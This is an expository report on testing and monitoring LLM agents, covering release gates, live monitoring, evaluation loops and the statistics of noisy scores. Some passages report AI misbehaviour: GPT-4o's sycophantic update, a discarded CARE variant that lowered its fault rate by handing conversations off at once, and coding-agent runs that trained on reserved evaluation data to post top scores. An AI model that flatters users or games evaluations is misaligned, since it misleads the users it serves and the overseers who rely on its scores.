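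A large sample does not help if the team measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after widespread complaints that it flattered users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model had even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

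Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over these testers. The company changed the model's system prompt late on a Sunday night and began a full rollback the next day.

Supporters of live observation can point out that public use exposed a problem that offline evaluations did not detect, and that OpenAI could return to the earlier model. But a live comparison had also failed to detect it, because people may like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI promised to let more users test its models before deployment and to expand its evaluations.

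### What agent developers do

Many teams that run agents already depend heavily on observing live use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, either in full service or in a pilot. Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark set, the equivalent of a golden set, and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

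The interviews suggest that teams often relied on live use for practical reasons. In regulated fields, they lacked public data and had to pay experts to create test cases, which could take months. One company adapted its voice agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single benchmark would have suited every client. For AI agents used in insurance, the real result might be a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient, which the team would learn about only later.

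Pan and colleagues also ran a survey, which received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in service or in a pilot. Only 31 of these respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% used human checking and 52% used a language model as a grader (they could choose more than one method). The 74% does not measure reliance on live observation, because human checking included experts reviewing answers during development as well as in service.

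Both samples were skewed towards the researchers' professional networks, and the main analysis covered only agents that had reached users. The study shows that teams can deploy an agent without a benchmark set, but not that doing so is safe. Showing that would require comparing failures between teams with and without a benchmark set, including teams whose agents never reached users.

### Evidence that monitoring works

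Teams that rely mainly on live observation need monitoring that detects failures and leads to a response. There is little evidence that existing monitoring does this. In their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues examined 94 academic and other sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

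Most of the sources without an evaluation came from outside academic publishing, and many were product websites. For example, the monitoring company Sentry says its product helped engineers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but the review classes this as a claim without a formal evaluation. A tool may work well even if nobody has published a test of it, but it is inconsistent to reject offline tests because they don't reproduce live conditions and then trust monitors that have had no live test.

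The review also found much more material on detecting problems than on diagnosing or fixing them. The only responses it lists are blocking unacceptable output and retraining automatically. It searched for work on monitoring, so it may have missed research on rollback in the literature on software releases. But no source described monitoring the whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business, so a team may see a failure without knowing which part to reverse.

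Too many alerts can also make people stop responding. If a team tracks 100 independent measurements and each has a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each day. Drift alarms add to the number of alerts. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and that people typically ignored most of them.

### Who pays for discovering failures

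The main objection to this approach is that the team discovers failures by exposing users to them. In the comparison between failure rates of 2% and 3%, about 3,800 customers receive the worse version. Around 114 of them experience a failure, 38 more than if they had kept the old version. Those customers may not have agreed to take part, and a later rollback may not repair the harm.

One reply is to have a person approve each important action. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied only recommended a repair, which an engineer then carried out. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The customer-support system in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* hands a conversation to an employee when it can't retrieve the necessary data or has low confidence in its answer. A wrong answer can still reach the customer if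 the system's confidence in it is high.

Approval also takes time. Checking the publisher's 500 daily cancellations at one minute each would take an employee more than eight hours. Rao and colleagues cite a concern that people monitoring AI systems live may be unable to keep up with the systems' speed and complexity.

Another reply is to limit what the agent can do. One team gave its agent read-only access, so it could investigate faults and write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Other teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there mattered less and experts were nearby. These measures reduce the harm, but the team also learns less. If the publisher's agent can only read customer records, the team can't find out from the trial whether it would cancel the right subscription.

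Exposing few customers has the same drawback. If the publisher sent only 1% of requests to the new version, it would expose five customers a day but need more than a year to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 3%. A small percentage can also be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a release to 1% of them would have reached 5 million.

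For high-risk features, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends deciding before a limited release which results will stop it. This prevents a team from explaining away bad results, but the release stops only after a bad result has occurred. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the team has to prevent it before any user is exposed. For safety-critical systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places offline tests and simulations first, then shadow running, and full release only after the team has tested its monitoring and rollback.

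## The case for joining testing and monitoring in one process

The third approach runs testing and monitoring as one continuous process. One detailed version is evaluation-driven development, which software researchers first proposed for LLM agents in November 2024. They want evaluation to guide work on an agent throughout its life, including the changes a team makes after release.

### How evaluation-driven development works

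The process has four steps, which a team repeats for as long as the agent is in use. First, the team writes an evaluation plan. It turns users' needs, the laws and rules that apply, and the planned design of the agent into scenarios to test. It ranks these by how much harm a failure would do, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people affected will accept. To set early thresholds, the researchers recommend working forward from the design to possible failures, and backward from the final harm to a limit for each part. Suppose the publisher can accept one wrongly cancelled subscription a month. At 500 requests a day, that is one in 15,000 requests, a rate that a suite of 200 runs cannot confirm. The team would therefore know while planning that it has to enforce the limit in code and check it while the agent is in use.

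In the second step, the team develops test cases. It chooses public benchmarks, collects specialist material such as tax rules, and works with experts on difficult situations. A language model can write extra cases for situations too rare to appear in the records. The team also uses logs and results from earlier versions, so the tests draw on experience from live use.

The third step is evaluation, offline before deployment and online afterwards. Both kinds score the final result and intermediate products, such as the agent's plan, the documents it retrieved and the output of its tools. People review cases that are risky or that the automated graders can't settle.

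The fourth step is to analyse the results and improve the agent. The agent can make some changes while it is running, such as switching to another tool after repeated failures or remembering that a user who said "monthly" meant "quarterly". Developers make larger changes, such as introducing a new model or redesigning a safeguard. The researchers warn that too many adjustments at runtime can make the agent unstable. These adjustments also change the system that passed the release gate, so the team needs to decide beforehand which ones the agent may make without another test.

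The researchers also propose a three-layer architecture. In the supply chain layer, developers prepare data, choose a model and build the system. They keep test cases, offline results and safety cases in a shared store. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The agent layer contains the running agent, with its tools, memory and safeguards. The operation layer contains the online evaluators and the software that records traces. Test cases, safety cases and baseline scores pass from development to operation, where the evaluators compare live behaviour with them. Traces, user feedback and newly found failures pass back to development, where they lead to new cases, revised safety arguments and changes to the agent.

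The name recalls test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test for a feature before it exists, sees the test fail, and then writes just enough code to make it pass. Google's *Evaluation-driven development* makes this comparison for people who write prompts. A short prompt is cheaper and faster to run, but it may leave out instructions the model needs. Developers can tell by repeated evaluation when they have cut too much.

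Test-driven development and agent testing both require people to define success before they build. In test-driven development, a test normally has one expected result, while an agent's tests measure a success rate. A test-driven suite is also largely complete when the feature is, but an agent's suite is never complete, because customers, tools and the model may change after release.

### A review of 161 sources and a tax assistant

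The researchers based their proposal on a review of 134 academic and 27 practitioner sources. Of the academic sources, 125 (93%) evaluated agents only before deployment, 3 only afterwards and 6 continuously. Of the practitioner sources, 12 (44%) described evaluation only before deployment, 4 only afterwards, and 11 (41%) described continuous evaluation. Only 29% of the academic sources reported using evaluation results to improve the design, compared with 81% of the practitioner sources.

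Part of this large gap is unsurprising, because most academics have no live service to monitor. The practitioner percentages are based on only 27 sources, so reclassifying three of them would move a figure by 11 percentage points. Companies that write about their methods may also take evaluation more seriously than those that don't. Most importantly, the shortage of continuous evaluation does not prove that it works better.

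The researchers evaluated their process by applying it to an assistant for Australian tax professionals. They worked with tax experts on the test cases, tested how well the assistant retrieved official documents, and used the results to remove redundant searches and irrelevant citations. They were involved mainly before deployment, so they tried the online part only in simulated pilots. They also compared the process with published accounts from practitioners, and checked the architecture against earlier designs and a standard list of software qualities. The evaluation shows that a team can follow the process and that it resembles what some companies already do. The researchers did not compare it with separate testing and monitoring, or establish that information from live use improved the tax assistant.

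### One failure from complaint to live check

The publisher's subscription agent is an example of how the full cycle would work. On 10 August, a customer asks it to cancel a magazine "after the September issue". The subscription is paid up to 31 August and renews monthly. The agent asks for confirmation, cancels the subscription and sends a polite email. The September issue does not arrive, and the customer complains.

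An employee opens the trace, which exists because the team decided during design to record every tool call with its parameters. The agent had called the cancellation tool without an end date, so the tool defaulted to the end of the current paid period. Monitoring had counted the run as a success because the agent got the customer's confirmation and then cancelled the right subscription. The design was also incomplete, since nobody had written a requirement for customers who want to leave later. The person responsible for the service decides that the agent should honour such requests.

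The team can now turn the trace into a labelled case. It removes the customer's name and address, keeps the starting data and the wording, and adds a label stating that the magazine should end on 30 September and the newspaper should continue. A person should check this label, because a program that copied the agent's behaviour into the test would make the wrong date, 31 August, the expected answer.

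*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured a similar danger in ordinary software. The researchers put 60,780 artificial faults into 145 past code changes and had language models write tests for the faulty versions. Without human checking, the tests enforced between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, meaning that they would fail if someone later corrected the code. The tests enforced faults more often than they revealed them.

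Next, the team runs the case 20 times on the current version. Suppose the agent omits the date in 12 runs, so the test detects the problem. The team first adds "always give an end date" to the prompt. The new case passes, but the release gate shows that the agent now invents dates for customers who didn't ask for one. The team removes the sentence and instead changes the cancellation tool to reject any call that states neither a date nor "end of paid period".

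If the repair is to a tool, the team can test it without calling the model again. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe software that records the inputs and outputs of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then replay some steps from the recording and run others with new code. Here, the program would replay the model's faulty request and run the new cancellation tool, which should reject it. If the repair were to the prompt, the team would need repeated runs with the real model, because the repair is meant to change the model's reply and the recording contains only the old one.

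Chawla and Koul tested the method on six incidents they built themselves, with a simulated model. In one, a tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the user wanted a trade of about $1,000. In all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded harmful action through again, and missed 141. No test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of the missed changes, because each recording covered a single input. The publisher should therefore add related cases with other dates and wordings, and some in which the customer wants to cancel immediately.

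The repaired version must then pass the whole suite. There is some evidence that such gates work. For *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed important safety rules from a system that handles support tickets, and compliance with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points on each of two sets of tickets. The gate rejected that version, which was an easy case to detect, but it also rejected a version that lowered compliance by only 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a gate approved 36 versions and flagged two for rollback over four weeks of development. It found invented product features and lost context that conventional tests had missed, but these counts don't show how many of its decisions were right.

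After release, the publisher adds a live check that flags conversations in which the customer mentions a future date but the agent's call doesn't contain one. If 3% of customers name a date, that is 15 conversations a day. A canary release to 5% of traffic would include only about five such conversations a week, so most of the evidence will come after full release. The team can also run the check on stored traces to find earlier customers who lost an issue and didn't complain.

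### What tests and monitoring need to share

The publisher could reuse its check because the tests and the live service recorded runs in the same format. If the formats had differed, someone would have had to rebuild each incident by hand, and most would never have reached the test suite. The scoring rules also have to match. A test that requires the right end date is of limited help if monitoring still counts every confirmed cancellation as a success. Each result needs to be labelled with the versions of the model, prompt, tools, data and scoring rules. Otherwise, if the score falls between July and August, it may be unclear whether the agent got worse or someone made the rules stricter.

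*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a "behavior contract", a document that states what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must hold back for lack of evidence. Every rule has a permanent number, which the tests, live safeguards and monitoring all use to refer to it. A retired rule keeps its number, so old results remain readable. Song's sample contract requires the agent to satisfy safety rules in every repeated trial and sets a target of at least 95% for quality rules. The paper includes worked examples but no controlled experiment.

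*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) describes 225 tests of the code around an agent. They run in 2.39 seconds without calling a language model, so developers can run them on every proposed change. Tests that call the real model cost money and run nightly or before a release.

Access to ground truth also differs. The team knows in the test that 30 September is correct, but in service the software may be unable to tell whether the customer meant the September issue or an issue that arrives in September. Song therefore allows a third verdict, "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, the team leaves it out of the percentage and reports it separately.

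Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, also do not take a lack of complaints as a sign of success, because users who fail without complaining are the first to leave. They studied a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. When users returned after a failed session, their next session repeated the earlier request in 38.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% after a successful session. Repeated requests are a late and imperfect signal, but they give monitoring some evidence about users who never leave a rating.

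### CARE for customer service

The most complete recent implementation comes from Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) set out to replace GPT-5.4 in Keeta's customer service with their own smaller model, which has 31 billion parameters. They trained the first version on past conversations, and each later version learned from the failures of the one before.

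While a version of the model handles part of the live traffic, a separate, leading commercial model inspects its conversations around the clock. The inspector receives the dialogue, the tool results and the company's procedures, but not the name of the model that wrote the replies or the ratings from earlier checks. One step analyses a suspicious conversation, and an independent reviewer then challenges the analysis. The next step separates confirmed failures into the model's mistakes and those caused by broken tools or faulty instructions. The developers use only the model's mistakes for training, cutting each conversation at the first wrong decision and adding a verified correction. A frozen copy of the model receives the correction, and the new version learns to match that copy's choices without receiving the correction itself.

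The new version then faces a simulation of 559 cases, which software compiles from the company's current procedures and then freezes. A separate program holds the simulated order data, so a refund counts only if that program carried it out, whatever the agent tells the customer. The inspection procedure also examines the simulated conversations for faults. With A as the percentage of cases passed and B as the percentage with a confirmed fault, the combined score is

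S = ½ × [A + (100 − B)]

A new version must score at least as high as the deployed one. It also goes through a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person must approve its promotion. The six versions served customers between 30 July and 15 October 2026, with these results:

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Cases with a confirmed fault | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
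| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | 4.6 points lower |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | 8.0 points lower |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 4.9 points lower |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 3.1 points lower |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.3 points higher |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | 1.7 points higher |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | – |

The last two differences in satisfaction could be due to chance, so the company's model had caught up with GPT-5.4 but not surpassed it. Replacing GPT-5.4 entirely would cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%, not counting the cost of research and extra staff.

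This is better evidence than a worked example because real customers used every version and GPT-5.4 served other customers at the same time. It does not isolate the benefit of joining testing to monitoring, because engineers also changed the software around the models during these months and no comparison group tried to improve its model without the loop. The offline measures were unreliable in the first round, when V1 improved on both but fell further behind in live satisfaction.

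### Agents built by people who are not engineers

CARE needs a team that can train models. Many agents have no such team, because employees in legal or purchasing departments built them with tools that require little or no programming. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) describe one such agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and whom it would alert, nobody knew.

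Levy and Berger propose continuous assurance, a recurring process that collects evidence of whether an agent is ready for use and sends any problem to the person responsible. It begins with a map of everything the agent depends on, such as its model, documents, permissions and schedule. From this, the assurance software derives a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that it can check repeatedly. For an agent that extracts data from technical documents, the contract might require that:

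- the source documents and their search index are reachable
- typical questions retrieve current and relevant material
- the tools run and return the expected fields
- the output has the required structure
- the agent has an owner and someone to contact if a check fails

The software repeats the checks on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a new model or an expired permission. When a check fails, it classifies the failure and suggests a repair. For a minor agent, it may only message the owner, but it may restrict an agent in regular business use until someone fixes the problem. The agent's creator has to explain the task but doesn't need to know how to run a monitoring system.

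The prototype does much less than the proposal describes. It is a customised version of ChatGPT that reviews the evidence a user gives it, and it runs repeatedly only if someone connects it to a scheduler. Levy and Berger tried it on six scenarios they had written, with the expected findings fixed in advance. In four scenarios, the prototype rated the agent not ready, for reasons such as a missing document or the lack of an owner. In the other two, it correctly reported that it lacked the evidence to decide. The trial shows that the checklist can produce sensible advice, but not how often the prototype misses failures or raises false alarms. The prototype can also get worse itself when its underlying model changes.

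### Overfitting to the tests

A team that repeatedly uses the same cases will start to fit its agent to them, even if it never trains on them. Suppose the publisher writes 20 versions of a prompt, each of which would succeed in 90% of requests, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 95% on average. The team will choose it and believe that it has halved the failure rate, although that version scored higher only by chance and will still fail in 10% of requests.

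Engineers can overfit to cases from live traffic too. If they adjust the prompt until it handles every recent complaint, they may fix little beyond those exact wordings. CARE keeps the failures it trains on apart from the cases it tests on, which removes the most direct form of the problem. But Jiang and colleagues compared four variants of the last training step on the 559 test cases and released the one with the highest combined score, so some of V5's offline advantage may be luck. The live comparison is more trustworthy on this point because it played no part in choosing the variant.

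The usual remedy is a held-back set, which developers don't see and the team uses only for release decisions. All cases from one incident should go in the same set. If the September complaint is in the development set and a paraphrase of it is in the held-back set, the paraphrase tests very little. Even a held-back set gradually becomes less useful, because every decision based on it reveals something about its contents. A joined process helps because the team can move old held-back cases into the development set and draw new ones from recent traffic.

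### When old failures crowd out new ones

Adding every incident to the golden set gradually changes what the score measures. Suppose the publisher starts with 40 cases that represent ordinary requests and adds five incidents a month. After two years the set has 160 cases, and 120 of them are incidents. If the agent passes all the incidents but only 80% of the ordinary cases, its overall score is 95%. It would pass a 95% release gate while failing one in five ordinary requests.

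Past incidents are also a poor guide to future ones. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, the tests located faults that the researchers had deliberately inserted, but they did not cover two of the real regressions the researchers replayed. Developers had written the tests for the other replayable regressions while fixing them, so replaying those could not show that the suite would have found the faults in advance.

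Random sampling of live traffic helps because it doesn't depend on complaints or on anyone's idea of a suspicious conversation. If employees read 50 random conversations a week, a failure that affects 2% of customers has a 64% chance of appearing in the first week's sample and a 98% chance of appearing within four weeks. A failure that affects one customer in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing within four weeks. CARE divides its inspection capacity among the most suspicious conversations, borderline ones, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that inspecting only the most suspicious conversations would reinforce the ranking program's existing tendencies.

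Each sample then needs its own failure rate. Suppose the publisher finds real failures in 24 of 30 complaints (80%) and 4 of 200 random conversations (2%). The first rate measures how often complaints are justified, and the second estimates how often the agent fails. Pooling the samples gives 28 out of 230, or 12%, which doesn't describe any group of customers. The gate should also treat old incidents separately, perhaps by requiring all repaired faults to stay repaired while measuring ordinary quality on a fresh sample. A team can combine samples if it knows what share of traffic each represents and weights them accordingly, as Ren and Ahn did after deliberately choosing many difficult sessions.

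### A system judged by its own loop

An adaptive system may use the same loop to find its failures, write corrections and test whether the new version is better. A mistake in the evaluator can then pass into the system, and the evaluator will approve the result.

CARE uses several outside checks. The model never inspects its own conversations, the simulated order data show whether an action really happened, and a person approves the release. These checks are less independent than they seem, because the inspection procedure that picks out failures for training also produces half of the offline score. If the procedure misses some kind of rudeness, the model won't learn to avoid that rudeness and the score won't fall. From V0 to V5, the rate of confirmed faults fell by 69%, while the share of simulated cases passed rose by only about one percentage point. The model may have become much better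 at the things inspection is meant to measure, or it may partly have learned the inspection procedure's biases. Customer ratings, the best outside evidence, indicate parity.

One discarded version shows why relying on a single score is dangerous. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the same corrections by a different method, and it learned to hand conversations to an employee in its first turn. Because it did so little, its rate of confirmed faults was 1.88%, slightly lower than the released version's. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, so the problem was clear from its combined score.

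Ren and Ahn add a second loop that tests the evaluation itself. They require that no measure improve when the service gets worse, and one of their own measures failed this test. Users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), apparently because many came back to try again. Once the researchers excluded repeated requests, the return rate was no longer higher after failures. They also discovered that their graders had been receiving only about 6% of the text of long reports, a limit meant to save money. When the graders received the full text of 20 of these reports, the share judged free of contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

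They also tested their release gate by splitting users at random into two groups that had received the same version. A simple comparison of individual replies raised at least one false alarm in 98% of 4,000 splits, because a few heavy users could shift the results. After they grouped the replies by user and adjusted the thresholds, the rate fell to 4.5%. When they inserted artificial defects, the gate had an 80% chance of catching a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed replies, but the rate of users repeating their requests had to rise by 18.1 points for the same chance of detection. The researchers found these weaknesses because they tested the evaluator against results they already knew. The three repairs their loop proposed for the agent had not yet gone live, so they had not yet shown that the improved evaluation made the agent better.

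## How many runs are needed to tell a real change from chance

Release gates, canary releases and processes that combine the two all compare scores, but a non-deterministic system's score varies from run to run even when the system hasn't changed. If this variation is larger than the drop in score caused by a regression, a worse version can pass the gate and go undetected in the canary release.

In Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one set-up of a coding agent led another by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on a single task. Jarmak then ran each set-up three times on five tasks. The overall lead shrank to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance, and the lead on the single task, which had come from one unusually low score, disappeared.

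### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the size of these chance movements in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 coding tasks. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the fix.

The researchers tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. One was the researchers' own simple nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each combination of model and scaffold at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of these 12 configurations on all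 500 tasks produced 60,000 attempts.

Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after running each version once, but two runs of the same version can differ by that much.

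Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and it was no lower than at the recommended setting in any of the six pairings. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this does not show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable. It did lower the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

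Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs token by token and found that they usually split within the first 1% of the text. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median split came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one case, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched one file and put its code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

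### One success in five, or five out of five

Repeated runs also allow a team to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Suppose the team has run each task m times and a given task succeeded c times. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Then, averaging over all tasks,

pass@k = average of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

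pass^k = average of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

The formulas calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If a task succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so its pass^5 is 22%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of five includes a success. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power would give 33% for pass^5, but this shortcut tends to be too high because 0.8 is itself an uncertain estimate.

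DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. If every task had been equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. The agent therefore solved some tasks almost every time and many others almost never, while its results on the rest varied by chance.

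The right figure to use depends on what happens after a failure. A coding agent whose work is tested automatically can retry until it passes, so pass@k describes its usefulness. The publisher's subscription agent acts on a customer's account at the first attempt, so a wrong cancellation does harm before anyone can retry.

### Measurements on newer models

These three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones, including Kimi-K3 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They studied agent evolution, in which a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, skills or memory and keeps the changes that raise its score. They evaluated unchanged agents up to 16 times. Their scores' standard deviation was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three benchmarks and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

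Better models gave steadier scores mainly on benchmarks where they already solved nearly every task. If a task succeeds with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. On Terminal-Bench, where models still had much room for improvement, typical noise stayed between 3.5 and 4.0 points for all the models tested. The benchmark also has fewer than 100 tasks, so a change in the result of one task moves the score by more than a point.

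A team that cares about one particular task may see even more variation relative to the differences it wants to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time.

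Replacing one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, a clear improvement across roughly 150 runs of each. A team that ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

Getting one good result takes far fewer runs than ranking two systems. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the best of three attempts, the median score rose by 0.0081, almost as much as the larger model had added. They first had to check for runs that broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on examples reserved for evaluation. Ten of the 312 runs did, including those with the seven highest scores.

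The amount of variation also depends on the kind of work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made four attempts at each of six scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering, such as a stronger base model, appeared in every attempt, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out long office tasks in business software. For four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, counting partial credit.

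### Calculating the number of runs

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference a team wants to detect, the approximate number of runs for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two single runs, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. If one version is really 2 points better, it will still score lower than the other in about 17% of single-run comparisons. With the same false-alarm rate and power as in the calculation for canary releases, nine runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

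| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points | σ = 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 318 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 80 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the numbers of runs for standard deviations up to 1.8. The numbers for 4.5, the highest standard deviation that Zeng and colleagues found, come from the same formula. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, so a team should decide beforehand the smallest change that would alter its decision. Using a similar calculation, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that they needed about 21 runs of each model to detect the effect of the larger one, and between 39 and 113 to tell two agents apart.

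The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the team knows σ. Where the table gives nine runs, a team that estimates σ from those same runs needs about ten. A team cannot estimate σ from one run of each version. Jarmak repeats a recommendation from reinforcement learning research to make at least 20 pilot runs.

Teams that store the result of every case can use fewer runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the variance between runs for each question, averages these variances and divides by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of the noise based only on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of Wang's estimate. The method assumes that chance affects each question independently. An overloaded server or an unannounced model update can shift many answers at once,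 and the team would notice that only by comparing whole runs.

Testing a change to the training method requires retraining for every repetition, because even a hundred runs of one trained copy would measure that copy precisely but provide almost no information about the method. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that one update to an agent gave results from 0.00 to 0.86 across five training runs. With that much variation, a real gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33% to 44% of single comparisons.

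### Variation between tasks

Nine runs can show that a version is better on those particular 500 tasks. It may not be better on similar tasks, because another 500 might be easier or harder for it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on the tested tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar tasks "generalized accuracy".

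Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of 200 runs on the publisher's golden set, with five runs on each of 40 cases, and half of the variance comes from differences between the cases. The 90% figure has a standard error of 1.5 points as an estimate of success on those 40 cases, but 3.7 points as an estimate of success on cancellation requests in general. The ordinary formula for 200 independent requests gives 2.1 points, which is too high for the first estimate and too low for the second.

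The formula fails because five runs of one case give more similar results than single runs of five different cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the runs of each case first and calculating the error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the same problem.

Different cases can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller treated the questions about each passage as one cluster, the standard error for a real model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The publisher would have the same problem with ten paraphrases of one complaint, or with many messages from one customer. Heavy users caused the false alarms in Ren and Ahn's release gate for this reason.

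### Comparing versions case by case

Differences between cases matter less when both versions face the same ones. If a case is hard for the old version it is usually hard for the new one, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. The variance of the difference between versions A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same cases.

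For example, the publisher might run both versions once on 200 unrelated cases. The old version passes 160 (80%) and the new one 172 (86%). From the totals alone, the gain is 6 points with a 95% margin of error of 7.3 points, so it could be chance. Suppose the individual results show that the versions agreed on 180 cases, the new one alone passed 16 and the old one alone passed 4. Comparing the versions case by case reduces the margin of error to 4.3 points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time.

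This improvement requires recording the result for each case, but no additional runs. Repeated runs can then make it larger. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that comparing two typical models by their totals can establish a difference only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

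### More runs or more tasks

Miller combines both sources of variation in one formula. With n cases and K runs of each case for each version, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n]

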